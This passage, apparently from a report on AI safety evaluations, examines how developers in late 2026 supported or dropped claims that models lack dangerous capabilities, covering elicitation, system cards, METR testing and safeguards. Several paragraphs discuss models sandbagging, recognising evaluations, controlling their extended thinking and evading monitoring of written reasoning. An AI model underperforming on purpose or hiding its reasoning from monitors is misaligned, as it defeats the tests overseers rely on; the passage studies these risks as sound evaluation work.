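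The disagreement is deeper when a model acts on its own, since a misaligned model might use abilities that no human has managed to elicit. Barnett and Thiergart accept that fine-tuning might work where people can supply examples, such as known software vulnerabilities, but not for superhuman abilities or entirely new kinds of attack. Redwood Research shares the worry about superhuman models but calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question" that experiments can help answer.

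Barnett and Thiergart are right that failing to find a dangerous ability isn't strong evidence on its own that the ability is absent. Positive controls partly answer this objection by showing how often the method would have found a similar ability. Testers can build these controls for the task in the sample argument, because they can use known flaws and check the answers automatically. Nobody can yet build one for an attack that no human has thought of, so the objection still holds for such attacks.

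### The claims developers still made in late 2026

By late 2026, the leading developers had dropped some inability claims and moved others to higher levels of danger. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1, its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons (*System Card*, 22 September 2026). At that level, a model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. Anthropic says the model has not reached CB-2, where it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

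| Model | Thresholds that the developer says it has reached | Inability claims that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | CB-1 | Below CB-2; well below human AI researchers |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | CB-1 | Below CB-2; far from replacing AI researchers; no sign of novel cyberattack capabilities |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | Critical in cybersecurity; High in biology and chemistry; High in AI self-improvement | Below Critical in biology and chemistry |
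| GPT-6.2 Sol (November) | Critical in cybersecurity; High in biology and chemistry | Below Critical in biology and chemistry; below High in AI self-improvement |

Anthropic's CB-2 claim for Opus 5.5 rests largely on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. The company found only modest differences between the two models, and Opus 5.5 had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. The claim therefore depends on the earlier judgement of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model describes as held "with some uncertainty". If testers underelicited Mythos 5.1, the comparison could lead Anthropic to underestimate Opus 5.5 too. Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of system cards, thought it reasonable in *Claude Opus 5* to judge a model released in July by its similarity to Mythos, but complained that the tests of autonomy had become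 so easy that they no longer distinguished between models.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 for CB-2 with human-run and automated evaluations, including the design of RNA sequences. Outside reviewers at MCNAIR noted that the conclusion depends heavily on labor-intensive evaluations. Experts can spot weaknesses that an automatic grader would miss, but they can judge only a limited number of attempts, so they could easily miss a rare success.

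Anthropic cites outside testing by METR (2026) as consistent with its view that Opus 5.5 is far from replacing its scientists in AI research. METR had access to the model through Anthropic's interface for 10 business days and used five tasks, including a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR asked whether AI was dramatically accelerating Anthropic's research. It did not set out to verify any threshold in the company's policies, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it. The result is useful independent evidence about research speed, but METR didn't offer it as an upper bound on the model's ability.

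A test of automated influence campaigns shows how quickly an inability claim can weaken. In July, Anthropic reported that the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 was well below the level needed to run such a campaign on its own. By September, the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second threshold for harmful manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive because the test used simulated people as targets and seemed to have reached its ceiling. A test that is too easy can no longer support an inability claim, even if the model is still harmless.

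Anthropic also makes a broader claim in its *Risk Report* (August 2026), that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. This is Claim 1 in a structured argument about misalignment. The company lists as limitations that those capabilities may be stronger than it believes and that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

One of Anthropic's checks for sandbagging was to read what models wrote during tests. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that Anthropic took a random sample of 1,000 records from dangerous-capability evaluations, including some from a helpful-only version, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 look for refusals, deliberate mistakes or signs that the tested model had considered either. This check takes little effort and can catch visible sandbagging, but a model that can control what it writes could avoid detection. Anthropic later found that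 Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at controlling the contents of its extended thinking, which makes finding no visible sandbagging less reassuring.

OpenAI gave up its most important inability claim in cybersecurity when it announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the top level in its Preparedness Framework. According to Rediff's *New AI Models From Tech Giants Raise Safety Concerns* (2026), the model got a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known vulnerabilities and found two previously unknown ones in an internal test. OpenAI then relied on safeguards. It delayed parts of the release by several weeks to strengthen its protections and initially limited the most advanced cyber features to vetted users. It no longer needed to show that its elicitation was thorough enough to support an inability claim, because the model had already demonstrated the capability.

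OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers two later models and has separate evaluations for High and Critical biological capabilities. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's conclusions that both models are at Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, and that GPT-6.2 Astra has reached High in AI self-improvement but Sol has not. Astra is the first model OpenAI has released after finding that it reached that level in self-improvement.

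A developer making an inability argument would need to explain the biology results carefully. Mowshowitz notes that scores fell slightly on the tests for High, with a little progress on those for Critical. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did, and was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. A small drop in scores could easily be noise or a side effect of training for other skills. But when a newer model does worse on a dangerous task and shows more signs of recognising that it is being tested, the developer should train it on that task and retest it before treating the lower score as evidence of inability.
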